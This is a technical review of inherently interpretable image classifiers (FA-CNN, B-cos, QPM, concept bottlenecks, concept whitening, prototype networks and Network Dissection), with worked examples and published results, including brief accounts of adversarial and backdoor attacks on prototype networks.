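| ResNet-18, simple recipe | 93.6% | 74.0% | 77.7% |
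| ResNet-50, simple recipe | 91.5% | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| ResNet-18, usual recipe | 94.9% | 77.3% | 83.4% |
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 94.5% | 78.1% | 83.0% |

The constraints do not lower accuracy compared with the same layers wired in the ordinary way. FA-CNN is one to two points behind the best ResNet trained with the usual recipe, and it is unclear how FA-CNN would do with that recipe. ImageNet-100 is a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes. At six channels per class, all 1,000 ImageNet classes would need 6,000 channels in every layer.

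Farvardin and Chapman also tested the heat maps by blanking out a growing share of each image's pixels, in an order taken from the map, and measuring accuracy. They describe the order as most important first, but their discussion makes sense only if the least important pixels go first, so that a good map keeps accuracy high. They compared FA-CNN with RISE and K-Occlusion, two perturbation methods, which repeatedly hide parts of an image and record how the class score changes. Up to 20 per cent removal, the perturbation methods did better, and blanking out the pixels they ranked lowest even raised accuracy. The methods were about equal between 40 and 60 per cent, and FA-CNN did better than K-Occlusion beyond 60 per cent. One likely reason FA-CNN did worse at first is that perturbation methods also find regions that are evidence against a class, whereas FA-CNN's channels can show only evidence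 for one. However, perturbation methods can need thousands of runs of the network for one map, while FA-CNN produces the maps for all classes in a single run.

This wiring does not give a channel a label more specific than its class. The network's head averages the six stork channels, so swapping two of them doesn't change any score, and nothing in the wiring makes any of them specialise in the beak or the legs. In one photograph of a stork, the averaged block was most active over the bird's head and upper leg in the last layers, but in early layers it was also active over the grass behind the bird. Later layers suppressed the grass, although the wiring did not require this.

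### B-cos networks: an exact path back to the pixels

FA-CNN's head fixes the computation after the last convolution, while B-cos networks make the earlier layers easier to interpret. *B-cos Networks* (2022) introduced the idea, and *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended it to most common architectures.

The total that an ordinary filter computes from its weights w and a patch x equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the patch has the same pattern as the weights and 0 if the two are unrelated, but large weights can produce a large total even when the cosine is low. The B-cos transformation removes this possibility and weakens poorly aligned responses further:

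B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Here ŵ is w scaled to length 1, and B is a constant the designer chooses. With B = 1, the second factor equals 1.

The input x = (3, 4) has length 5. Weights of (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction, so the cosine is 1 and the B-cos output is 5 for any B. Weights of (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.6 with the input. An ordinary filter would output 3 with these weights and 30 with weights of (10, 0), which is more than the aligned filter's 5. The B-cos output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 for B = 2 and about 1.4 for B = 2.5, however large the original weights. The B-cos output never exceeds the length of the input, and equals it only when the weights and input align.

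One can also read the formula as an ordinary filter whose weights depend on the input. For B = 2, the weights (1, 0) become (0.6, 0) on this input, and 0.6 × 3 is again 1.8. A whole layer is then a matrix applied to its input, and a sequence of layers is a product of matrices, which is itself a single matrix:

f(x) = W(x) x

Suppose the two filters above feed a second layer with one filter, whose weights are (0, 1). Its input is (1.8, 5), which has length 5.31, so the cosine is 5/5.31 = 0.94 and the output is 5 × 0.94 = 4.70. Multiplying through the layers gives 0.94 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.56, 0.75) as the combined weights on the original input. The first number in the original input contributed 0.56 × 3 = 1.69 and the second 0.75 × 4 = 3.01, which add up to the output of 4.70. The same calculation works for any channel at any depth and shows exactly how much each pixel contributed to the channel's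 value.

Networks that set negative totals to zero also reduce exactly to one matrix per image, provided they have no added constants. However, *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the B-cos idea to graphs, notes that the weights in such a matrix generally don't line up with anything in the input. The weights in a B-cos network should line up, because training rewards a high score for the correct class and each unit can reach its maximum output only by aligning with its input. Unlike the reduction to one matrix, this alignment depends on training, so it needs to be checked in each trained network.

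Böhle and colleagues removed all constants from their convolutional networks so that the pixels' contributions would add up to the score. Some networks then learned to use the edges of the image as a substitute for the constants. The edges contributed a large positive amount to every class, and the object mainly lowered the scores of the wrong classes. The contribution maps showed this correctly, but a person looking at them would have seen a bright border instead of an object. Böhle and colleagues solved the problem by changing the training targets so that training put less pressure on the networks to lower the other classes' scores.

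In results from 2023, a B-cos ResNet-50 reached 75.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet after a standard training run, 0.2 points below the ordinary version. Across eleven architectures, the drop in accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 2.0 points. With longer training, a B-cos ResNet-152 reached 80.2 per cent, 2.1 points below its ordinary counterpart, but a B-cos ConvNeXt, a newer design, was 5.0 points below its own. Raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.8 to 92.4 per cent, while the contributions became better localised.

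To measure localisation, Böhle and colleagues assembled grids of nine photographs from different classes and calculated how much of the positive contribution to a class fell on the right photograph. An even spread would score 11 per cent. The B-cos ResNet-50 scored 90.2 per cent, while integrated gradients, a popular method for explaining trained networks, scored about 27 per cent on the ordinary ResNet-50. The conditions were favourable, because the grids used images that the networks had classified correctly and with the most confidence.

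The maps show which pixels drove a response, but a person still has to identify what those pixels have in common. Böhle and colleagues did this by hand for directions in a layer of a B-cos DenseNet-121 and found responses to bicycle wheels, red beaks and faces with headgear, across changes in colour, size and pose. A direction can combine several channels, so the result is little evidence about single channels, and the network's wiring does not tie channels to classes either.

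### QPM: a few shared channels per class

FA-CNN gives every class its own channels. *QPM* (Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model; Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps fewer channels than there are classes, so classes have to share them. The standard version has 50 channels, and each class uses exactly five, the usual maximum, chosen with the limits of human working memory in mind. A class's score is the unweighted sum of its five pooled values, with no added constant. On average, a channel serves 20 of the 200 species in CUB-2011, a collection of bird photographs, and 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet.

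Training has three stages. The first is ordinary training with an extra term, the feature diversity loss, which rewards channels for being active in different places:

L_div = −Σ_{i,j} max_d ŝ_d(i, j)

Here ŝ_d is the feature map of channel d, scaled so that its values add up to one and then multiplied by the channel's relative activation and its share in the predicted class's weights. Suppose two equally active channels matter equally to the class, which gives each a factor of 0.71. The loss is −0.71 if both have a single peak at the same position, because only one peak counts, and −1.41 if the peaks are at different positions. For ImageNet, Norrenbrock and colleagues skipped this stage and started from a network that others had trained.

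The second stage chooses the channels and assigns them to classes by solving a quadratic programme, an optimisation problem whose objective contains products of two variables:

maximise Σ_{c,d} a_cd w_cd s_d − Σ_{d,d′} r_dd′ s_d s_d′ + Σ_d b_d s_d

The variables s_d and w_cd are 0 or 1. The network keeps channel d if s_d is 1, and class c uses that channel if w_cd is 1. The number a_cd is the correlation, over the training images, between channel d's pooled value and membership of class c. The second term penalises pairs of channels that correlate with the same classes, and the third favours channels whose activity is concentrated in a small area. The solution must keep 50 channels and assign five to each class, with no two classes getting the same five.

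A smaller problem shows how the terms interact. Suppose the network may keep three of four channels and give each class two, and the correlations are these:

| Channel | Rottweiler | Doberman |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

By correlation alone, the best choice is channels 1, 2 and 4, with 1 and 2 assigned to the Rottweiler and 1 and 4 to the Doberman, for a total of 2.0. But channels 1 and 2 are near duplicates, and the penalty for keeping both outweighs the gain. The solution therefore keeps channels 1, 3 and 4, with 1 and 3 assigned to the Rottweiler and 1 and 4 to the Doberman, for a total of 1.9.

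In the third stage, the assignments stay fixed while training adjusts the rest of the network to them.

The programme's solution is close to a true optimum. The solver works on a slightly relaxed version of the problem, and when Norrenbrock and colleagues spent three days on the full version for the bird data, they improved the objective by 0.5 per cent but got a network 0.1 points less accurate. However, the correlations describe the channels before the third stage, which changes what the channels respond to, so an optimal assignment guarantees nothing about the finished channels.

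The structure does guarantee how two classes compare. If they share four channels, their scores differ by exactly the difference between the two channels they don't share, whatever the image. In the network trained on ImageNet, Rottweiler and Doberman differ only in a channel that appears to respond to the head. Consistent with this, the network mistook one Doberman, whose head was hidden, for a Rottweiler.

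Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *CHiQPM*, improved the method later the same year. They force the most similar classes to share all but one channel, and set negative channel values to zero, so that a channel can only add to a score. With ResNet-50, the accuracies are:

| Network | Final channels | CUB-2011 birds | Stanford Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
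| QPM | 50 | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |
| CHiQPM | 50 | 85.3% | 91.9% | 75.3% |

Losing less than one point on ImageNet with a fortieth of the channels is a strong result, and PICNN lost more on far fewer classes. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) put the same kind of final layer on DINOv2, a vision transformer, without changing its weights, and reached 88.3 per cent on uncropped bird photographs.

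CHiQPM can also return a set of classes when the evidence doesn't separate them. If the channels for a black bird's body respond but the one for a red eye does not, it can return several species of black bird. A statistical technique called conformal prediction guarantees that such sets contain the right class at a chosen average rate, as long as new images come from the same source as those used for calibration. When the chosen rate was 88 per cent, the sets contained 1.22 species on average. At 95 per cent they contained 9.05, compared with 2.41 for a standard method that ignores the channels. This guarantee also concerns classes, so it would hold even if every channel had the wrong label.

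### What the shared channels respond to

A channel shared by 100 classes is unlikely to detect only one of them, but it need not respond to a single feature that they all have. Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge in *QPM* that their channels are polysemantic. Their best evidence is a channel that separates the Bronzed Cowbird from the Shiny Cowbird, apparently by the Bronzed Cowbird's red eye. CUB-2011 records which photographs show a red eye. Among photographs of these two species, the channel's value was higher by almost four times its mean when a red eye was present. Across all 200 species, most of this sensitivity disappeared because the channel also responded to other things on other birds. They suggest that channels are monosemantic among similar classes and polysemantic overall, though they offer the cowbird channel only as an anecdote. In *MonoQPM* (2026), Norrenbrock, Zimmermann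 and colleagues found that channels averaged more than two meanings in every bird, car and aircraft network they tried.

The fixed assignments can make a channel's meaning less clear. When two classes share all but one channel, raising the shared channels raises both scores equally, so almost all the gradient from the classification loss goes to the one channel that differs. In a three-class example in *CHiQPM*, the gradient on that channel is about 4,000 times the gradient on the shared ones. Training therefore pushes a channel that should respond to a red eye to also respond to anything else that occurs on the same species.

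To counter this, CHiQPM adds a feature grounding loss:

L_feat = −(mean of the class's channels − mean of all other channels) / highest channel value

The loss rewards all five channels of the correct class equally. Raising a shared channel therefore lowers the loss as much as raising the distinguishing one, provided neither has the highest value. For example, if the five channels have a mean of 2.0, the others have a mean of 0.5 and the highest value is 3.0, the loss is −0.5. On the birds, accuracy stayed at 85.3 per cent when the loss was added, and the share of non-zero channel values fell from 39.9 to 22.3 per cent. A measure of how strongly each channel responds to its best-matching annotated attribute, relative to the channel's average value, rose from 3.0 to 3.8.

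Zimmermann and colleagues measured how much of the activation behind a prediction fell on the bird or right beside it. The share was 60.7 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50, 82.9 per cent for a ResNet-50 with QPM and 95.0 per cent for DINO-QPM. A label that names part of a bird is therefore more plausible for the QPM channels than for ordinary ones, although the measure doesn't show which part of the bird a channel responds to.

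### Fixing the competition or the starting point

In *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks*, Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras (2024) make channels compete with each other instead of assigning them to classes. Their network, ExplaiNet, multiplies each channel's value at a position by one plus its softmax share among all channels there. For example, values of 2, 1 and 0 have shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so they become 3.33, 1.24 and 0. They prove that this gives the strongest channel larger weight updates than its rivals, but conjecture that the effect is only well behaved with stronger regularisation or moderate values. They then describe each position by the ranking of its strongest channels, group similar rankings, and fit a separate probabilistic model to explain the predictions from these groups. The proof covers how channels specialise during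 training but does not identify what they specialise in. The tests used only small images, such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

Starting from a known algorithm is the one approach that does fix what channels respond to, at least at first. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) set the initial weights of a texture classifier so that it carries out the scattering transform, which measures how an image varies at chosen scales and in chosen directions. Every channel therefore has a correct description before training. Training then adapts the network to real textures but keeps the weights within a set distance of their starting values. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under a stability condition, their bound on the gap between training error and error on new images grows in proportion to this distance. The bound concerns accuracy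 and doesn't cover the channel descriptions. Because the distance is a total over all weights, training could concentrate most of the change in a few filters and make their original descriptions wrong.

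## Channels given a name or an example during training

Designers can also choose the labels first and train the channels to fit them. A concept bottleneck has one unit for each concept on a list, and each unit is trained on annotated images to respond to its concept. Concept whitening assigns concepts to a few channels in a layer and leaves the others unassigned. Prototype networks use pictures as labels. Each prototype represents a patch of a training photograph, and the network compares new images with it. A trained channel may still respond to something other than its label, and experiments have found such failures in all three designs.

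### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a classifier into two parts. The first part, g, predicts a list of named concepts, such as "black wing", from the image x. The second part, f, predicts the class from this list alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Such a network is built by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept. In the bird classifier, each unit is a weighted sum of the pooled channels. Because pooling takes an average, combining the feature maps with the same weights and then pooling would give the same number. Each concept unit is therefore the pooled value of one extra channel.

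Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from its predictions. Joint training adjusts both at once with the loss

L = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_j(g_j(x), c_j)

where L_Y is the classification loss, L_j is the loss for concept j, and λ sets how much the concepts matter. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and the units could stand for anything.

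The bird classifier used 112 attributes from CUB-2011:

| Network | Species errors | Concept errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 3.1% |

The ordinary network has no concept units, so Koh and colleagues measured its concept errors by fitting linear classifiers to its layers after training. In a second task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, the bottleneck models used ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and did at least as well as the ordinary network.

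The low concept errors on birds are weaker evidence than they look. The annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote per species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wing". A unit could then get this label right for every crow by recognising crows from their beaks. A test with changed backgrounds is somewhat reassuring. They pasted each species onto its own type of scenery for training and shuffled the pairings for testing. The ordinary network got 62.7 per cent of the birds wrong and the joint bottleneck 48.2 per cent. They attribute the difference to several species sharing each concept, so that a concept appears against several backgrounds.

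The design's main attraction is that a person can correct a unit and see the prediction change, which directly tests the unit's causal role. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 grades. But in a joint network with λ = 0.01, replacing all the predicted concepts with the true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate. The second part of that network must have relied on information in the units' values other than the named concepts.

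### Extra information in a named unit

Researchers call this concept leakage. Suppose that gulls and terns both have white wings, and that the "white wing" unit gives a probability of 0.8 on gulls and 0.9 on terns. Rounded to yes or no, the two answers are the same, but a classifier that receives the probabilities can tell the species apart. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as

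I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is entropy, c stands for the rounded ("hard") concepts and ĉ for the probabilities ("soft" concepts). If the two birds are equally common, one bit of uncertainty about the species remains after the hard answer and none after the soft one, so the leakage is one bit.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage occurs even in sequential training, where the concept units are trained before the classifier rather than together with it. Their network classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both was always no, and without leakage the classifier would have done no better than guessing. It was right 69 per cent of the time, because the probability the network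 assigns to "is a 4" depends on how much the image looks like a 4, and that differs between the other digits.

In a second experiment, the network had to predict whether at least two of three independently drawn numbers were positive. It had named units for the signs of only the first two numbers. If those signs agree, they determine the answer, and if they differ, the answer depends on the third number. A classifier that knows only the first two signs can therefore reach an AUC of at most 0.875. The jointly trained network reached 0.999 because the two named units also carried information about the third number. Each unit predicted the third sign with an AUC of about 0.75.

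One remedy is to pass on only hard, yes-or-no concepts. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that this lowered accuracy only slightly, from 67.5 to 67.3 per cent on the birds and from 39.3 to 38.0 per cent on CIFAR-100. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a lot about an image, because ten of them allow 1,024 patterns.

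*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) goes further and does not train the second part. A fixed table assigns concepts to each class, so two classes with the same concepts always get the same score, and only concepts that the classes don't share can separate them. The paper concludes that this eliminates leakage, but the table only restricts which units can separate two classes, much as QPM's fixed assignments do. One of those units could still vary with something other than its concept.

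Some researchers defend leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes information about other concepts from information about the class, and points out that a classifier restricted to the bottleneck can lose much of its accuracy. If the list of concepts is incomplete, the network may need the leaked information to be useful. Mahinpei and colleagues also see leakage as a diagnostic, because a large gap between soft and hard accuracy suggests that the list lacks something the task needs. But leakage remains a defect for someone who wants to trust a unit's label, wherever the network depends on the leaked information.

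### Concept labels from image-text models

Oikarinen and colleagues introduced label-free bottlenecks in 2023, which avoid the expense of annotating every training image with dozens of concepts. As Park describes the method, a language model proposes a list of concepts, and a filter removes the unsuitable ones. CLIP, a model trained on images and text, then scores how well each remaining concept fits each training image. A new layer on top of a frozen network learns to reproduce these scores, and a linear classifier with few non-zero weights predicts the class from the layer's outputs.

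The names are then only as reliable as CLIP's ratings, and Park warns that these may not reflect what an individual image shows. If CLIP rates every photograph of a crow highly for "black wing", even when the wings are hidden, the unit will learn to do the same. Measuring the unit against those ratings would not reveal the mistake. The units also produce continuous values, so leakage is possible.

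Park's own contribution concerns corrections. In most bottlenecks, correcting one concept leaves the others as they were, although a bird with a black crown usually has a black throat too. Park adds hidden groups, each standing for a typical combination of concepts:

p(c | x) = Σ_k π_k(x) Π_j p_kj(x)^{c_j} (1 − p_kj(x))^{1 − c_j}

Here π_k is the probability that the image belongs to group k, and p_kj is the probability of concept j within that group. Suppose there are two equally likely groups, and "black crown" and "black throat" each have a probability of 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The probability of a black throat is initially 0.5. If a person confirms the black crown, the group probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, and the probability of a black throat rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

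In November 2026, Park reported 72.4 per cent accuracy on the birds with this method, five points more than either the soft or the hard bottleneck, although it passes on only hard concepts. On CIFAR-10 it reached 71.5 per cent, against 69.6 for the soft bottleneck. An ordinary ResNet-18 gets about 95 per cent on that dataset, but differences between the networks and their training may account for part of that gap. The method makes corrections more effective, but a correction now acts through several units, so its effect no longer measures the causal role of the corrected unit alone.

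### Concept whitening

A bottleneck forces every prediction through the named concepts. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, instead name a few channels inside an otherwise ordinary network. They replace a batch normalisation layer, which rescales each channel to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a layer that also removes the correlations between channels and then rotates the result:

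z′ = QᵀW(z − μ), with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹ and QᵀQ = I

The vector z holds the values of all channels at one position, μ is their mean and Σ their covariance matrix. Multiplying by W, called whitening, makes the channels uncorrelated. They stay uncorrelated under any rotation Q, so training is free to choose the rotation that best matches the concepts. It looks for axes q_j that

maximise Σ_j (1/n_j) Σ_{x in X_j} q_j · W(z(x) − μ)

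where X_j is a set of n_j example images of concept j. In other words, images of aeroplanes should have high values on the aeroplane axis.

Take two channels that each have a variance of 5 and a covariance of 4, which is a correlation of 0.8. One suitable W turns the values (a, b) into ((2a − b)/3, (2b − a)/3). Suppose the average images of two concepts, measured from the overall mean, are as follows:

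```
              original    whitened    rotated
aeroplanes    (5, 4)      ( 2, 1)     (2.24, 0)
beds          (0, 3)      (-1, 2)     (0, 2.24)
```

After whitening, the two concepts lie at right angles, and the rotation gives each its own channel. Whitening does not always put concepts at right angles. If the whitened averages were (2, 1) for aeroplanes and (1, 2) for beds, the best rotation would leave them unchanged, and aeroplanes would still have an average value of 1 on the bed axis. Chen, Bei and Rudin acknowledge that requiring uncorrelated channels may be too strict for concepts that occur together, such as "airplane" and "sky".

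They trained networks to recognise scenes in the Places365 collection, with cropped objects from another collection, MS COCO, as the concept examples. Training alternated between the two, and started from finished networks that needed just one more pass through the data. Across four architectures, accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +0.2 points. In a ResNet-18, they measured how well each named channel separated its concept from the other 79 kinds of object, by AUC:

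| Concept | Layer 2 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 0.818 | 0.993 |
| Bed | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| Person | 0.757 | 0.966 |

The label "aeroplane" fits the channel in layer 16 but not the one in layer 2, where the images that produced the highest values mostly showed a white or grey object on a blue background. An early layer cannot represent an aeroplane, so the channel learned the closest simple pattern instead.

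Concept whitening makes images of different concepts less similar inside the network, an effect that concept labels alone did not produce. In layer 16 of an ordinary ResNet-18, images of different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding a loss for classifying the concepts left it at about 0.74, while concept whitening reduced it to 0.05.

Chen, Bei and Rudin tested the channels' causal role by shuffling one channel's values between images and measuring how much the loss grew. Shuffling the "aeroplane" channel hurt recognition of airfields but not bedrooms. In a network for skin lesions, they named two of the 512 channels. Shuffling the channel for patients under 20 had almost no effect, while the channel for lesions of at least 10 mm mattered more than most. The most important channel had no name and seemed to respond to lesion borders.

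Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage here too. They trained a whitened network to recognise digits below 4 and aligned two channels with "is a 1" and "is a 2". Any single channel, named or unnamed, was still enough to predict whether the digit was a 1, a 2 or a 3. This is partly because uncorrelated channels can depend on each other. If one channel takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and another is its square, their correlation is zero, yet the first determines the second. The AUC is also computed from one number per feature map, while the next layer receives the whole map.

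### Prototypes: an example in place of a name

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built ProtoPNet, which classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. Its last convolutional layer describes each of 7 × 7 positions by a vector z with one value per channel. A prototype p is a vector of the same length, and its similarity to the image is

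s(p) = max over positions of log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)]

where ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance and the small constant ε keeps the score finite. With two channels, ε = 0.0001 and a prototype of (0.8, 0.4), a position with the values (0.9, 0.2) has a squared distance of 0.05 and a score of 3.0. A position with (0.1, 0.7) has a squared distance of 0.58 and a score of 1.0. If these are the only positions, the prototype's similarity is 3.0. The scores at all positions form a map, so a prototype is in effect an additional channel that measures distance instead of multiplying and adding.

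Each class has ten prototypes. At first, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. Training pulls some patch of each image towards a prototype of the correct class and pushes all patches away from the prototypes of other classes. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training images of its class, so the network can display a picture for it. A last step adjusts the weights and shrinks most of the negative ones towards zero. For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the similarity was 6.5 for a head prototype and 4.4 for a wing prototype. With weights of 1, these two would add 10.9 to the class score.

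On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 points below the ordinary version of the same network to 2.9 points above it. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review, gives the usual reasons for calling such networks interpretable: the final layer is linear, it uses only the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the architecture and establish how a prototype affects the classes, but the third is an empirical claim. A picture of a head also does not show whether the prototype responds to the head's shape, colour or something else in the patch.

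### Channels that act as prototypes

PIP-Net, which Nauta and colleagues published in 2023, has no separate prototypes. As *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) explains, each channel of the last convolutional layer can serve as one. With the network ConvNeXt-Tiny, *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) counts 768 of them. At each position, a softmax turns the channel values into shares. The network keeps each channel's highest share anywhere in the image, s_k, and computes the score of class c as

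ℓ_c = Σ_k w_ck s_k, with w_ck ≥ 0

Since no weight is negative, a channel can only add to a score, and training drives most weights to zero.

Before it learns the classes, PIP-Net learns to assign the same patch to the same channel in two altered versions of an image. The loss at each position is −log(z′ · z″), where z′ and z″ are the channels' softmax shares in the two versions. If three channels have the values 5, 1 and 0, their shares are 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01. The loss is 0.05 if both versions give these shares, and 3.4 if the first two channels swap places in one version. If two channels have half each in both versions, the loss is 0.69, so training also favours giving one channel most of the share. A second loss prevents a few channels from dominating everywhere by requiring every channel to be active somewhere in each batch of images.

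Because a PIP-Net channel has no stored patch, people interpret it by looking at the image patches that activate it most, as they do when labelling channels in ordinary networks. Training makes these patches consistent under small changes to the image but does not ensure that a person can name them. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often encounter prototypes without a clear concept.

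### Close in numbers, different to the eye

A prototype explains a decision only if patches that are similar by the network's measure also look similar to people. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether this holds for ProtoPNet, and whether patches that look similar to people are also similar by the network's measure.

First they looked for patches that the network rates as similar but people do not. They took correctly classified photographs and changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for people to see, to move a prototype's best match to another part of the image. In one example, a head prototype then matched the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the head had received before the change. The network still classified the altered birds in their examples correctly. They moved the match for at least one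 of the five best-matching prototypes in 99.5 per cent of 200 photographs with ResNet-18 and in 93 per cent with ResNet-34.

Such noise also fools ordinary networks, and an attacker has to add it. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that training on altered images reduces the success rates to 34 and 27 per cent but lowers accuracy by about 20 points.

In their second experiment, they applied strong JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, a fault that can occur by accident when images come from different sources. With ResNet-18, the network's accuracy was 80.2 per cent on test photographs compressed in the same way, but 44.8 per cent on the originals. The network had learned to use compression as evidence of the species, while its explanations still showed ordinary parts of birds. Compressing training images at random, regardless of species, nearly closed the gap,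 with accuracies of 74.7 and 76.3 per cent, but this remedy requires already knowing about the compression.

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) attacked a prototype network by replacing its example pictures. They trained ProtoViT, which is built on a vision transformer, to recognise birds, then replaced every prototype with the most similar patch from a collection of car photographs and trained the network a little further. The best of three versions still recognised 85.7 per cent of the birds, compared with 87.2 per cent before, and the other two lost 2.5 and 6.7 points. In the version that lost 2.5 points, one explanation matched a bird's eye with a car headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of a maximum of 4.

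This result is possible because the classification depends on a prototype's numbers, and some patch in a large collection of cars will have numbers close to those of a bird's wing. Good accuracy is therefore not evidence that the displayed pictures mean what they seem to. The swap was deliberate, whereas normal training takes each picture from the right species. But a plausible picture may hide the problem, because people tend to see the resemblance they expect. In 2026, Norrenbrock and colleagues still described the similarity measure in prototype networks as typically unpredictable to humans.

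Because PIP-Net has no stored patches to replace, Baniecki and Biecek attacked it by retraining a skin-lesion network to reverse its diagnosis when a small pattern appeared in a corner of the image. With a ConvNeXt network, the pattern worked on 91 per cent of images, accuracy on images without the pattern fell by 0.1 points, and the explanations changed little. They expect such an attack to be easier to discover in a concept bottleneck, where a person can compare a name such as "bone spur" with the X-ray, but they did not test one.

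## Labelling channels by their overlap with annotated images

Ordinary training, without concept labels or prototypes, also produces channels that match concepts. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained an AlexNet network on 2.4 million photographs labelled only by scene type, with 205 categories such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each channel, they showed crowd workers the 60 images that activated it most, cropped to the active region, and asked what the images had in common. In the last pooling layer, 141 of 256 channels detected objects, including 15 for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps.

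The channels mostly detected objects that help to tell scenes apart. The number of channels that detected an object correlated at 0.84 with the number of scene types for which it was the most informative object, but only at 0.54 with how common it was. The network had apparently learned to detect beds, for example, because a bed is good evidence of a bedroom.

### Network Dissection step by step

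Asking people about every channel is slow, so Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used annotated images instead in *Network Dissection*. They combined five existing collections into one called Broden (from "broadly and densely labeled"), which has over 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts. Most concepts are labelled pixel by pixel, while scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. Software also gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

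The method requires no training. It runs every Broden image through the network and records the channel's feature maps. It then sets a threshold T_k for channel k, chosen so that only 0.5 per cent of the channel's values, over all positions in all images, exceed it. Next, it enlarges each feature map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages, so a point midway between a 4 and an 8 gets a 6. The region above the threshold is the channel's mask M_k(x) for image x. Finally, the method compares this mask with the mask L_c(x) of each concept c:

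IoU_{k,c} = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The bars stand for the number of pixels. The sums include only images with at least one label of the same category as c, because an image without material labels, for instance, may still contain wood. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the channel's label if that IoU exceeds 0.04. Bau and colleagues score a layer by its number of "unique detectors", which is the number of different concepts among its channels' labels.

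Suppose one photograph shows a car, and the enlarged feature map and two of the concept masks look like this:

```
feature map     wheel           car
0 0 2 2 0 0     . . . . . .     . . x x . .
0 3 4 4 3 0     . . . . . .     . x x x x .
3 8 7 4 9 3     . x . . x .     x x x x x x
0 7 0 0 5 0     . x . . x .     . x . . x .
```

With a threshold of 6, the channel is active on four pixels. Three of them lie on the wheels, which cover four pixels, so the IoU for "wheel" is 3/5 = 0.60. All four lie on the car, which covers 14 pixels, so the IoU for "car" is 4/14 = 0.29, and the label is "wheel". A second photograph with four active pixels but no wheel or car adds four pixels to both unions, so the scores fall to 3/9 = 0.33 and 4/18 = 0.22. Such false alarms, added up over thousands of images, are one reason real scores are so low.

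### How the threshold affects the label

If the threshold for the first photograph is lowered to 2.5, the channel is active on 12 pixels, all of them on the car. "Wheel" now scores 4/12 = 0.33 and "car" scores 12/14 = 0.86, so the label changes to "car". Both labels are correct, because the channel responds strongly to wheels and more weakly to the rest of the car. The threshold determines which label it gets.

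The threshold also makes some labels almost impossible to assign. Suppose black covers 20 per cent of all pixels in the dataset. A channel active on 0.5 per cent of the pixels, all of them black, would have an IoU of 0.5/20 = 0.025 and get no label. If the threshold let through 1 per cent, the same channel could reach 0.05 and get the label. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used 1 per cent and took its concept masks from a segmentation network instead of human annotators.

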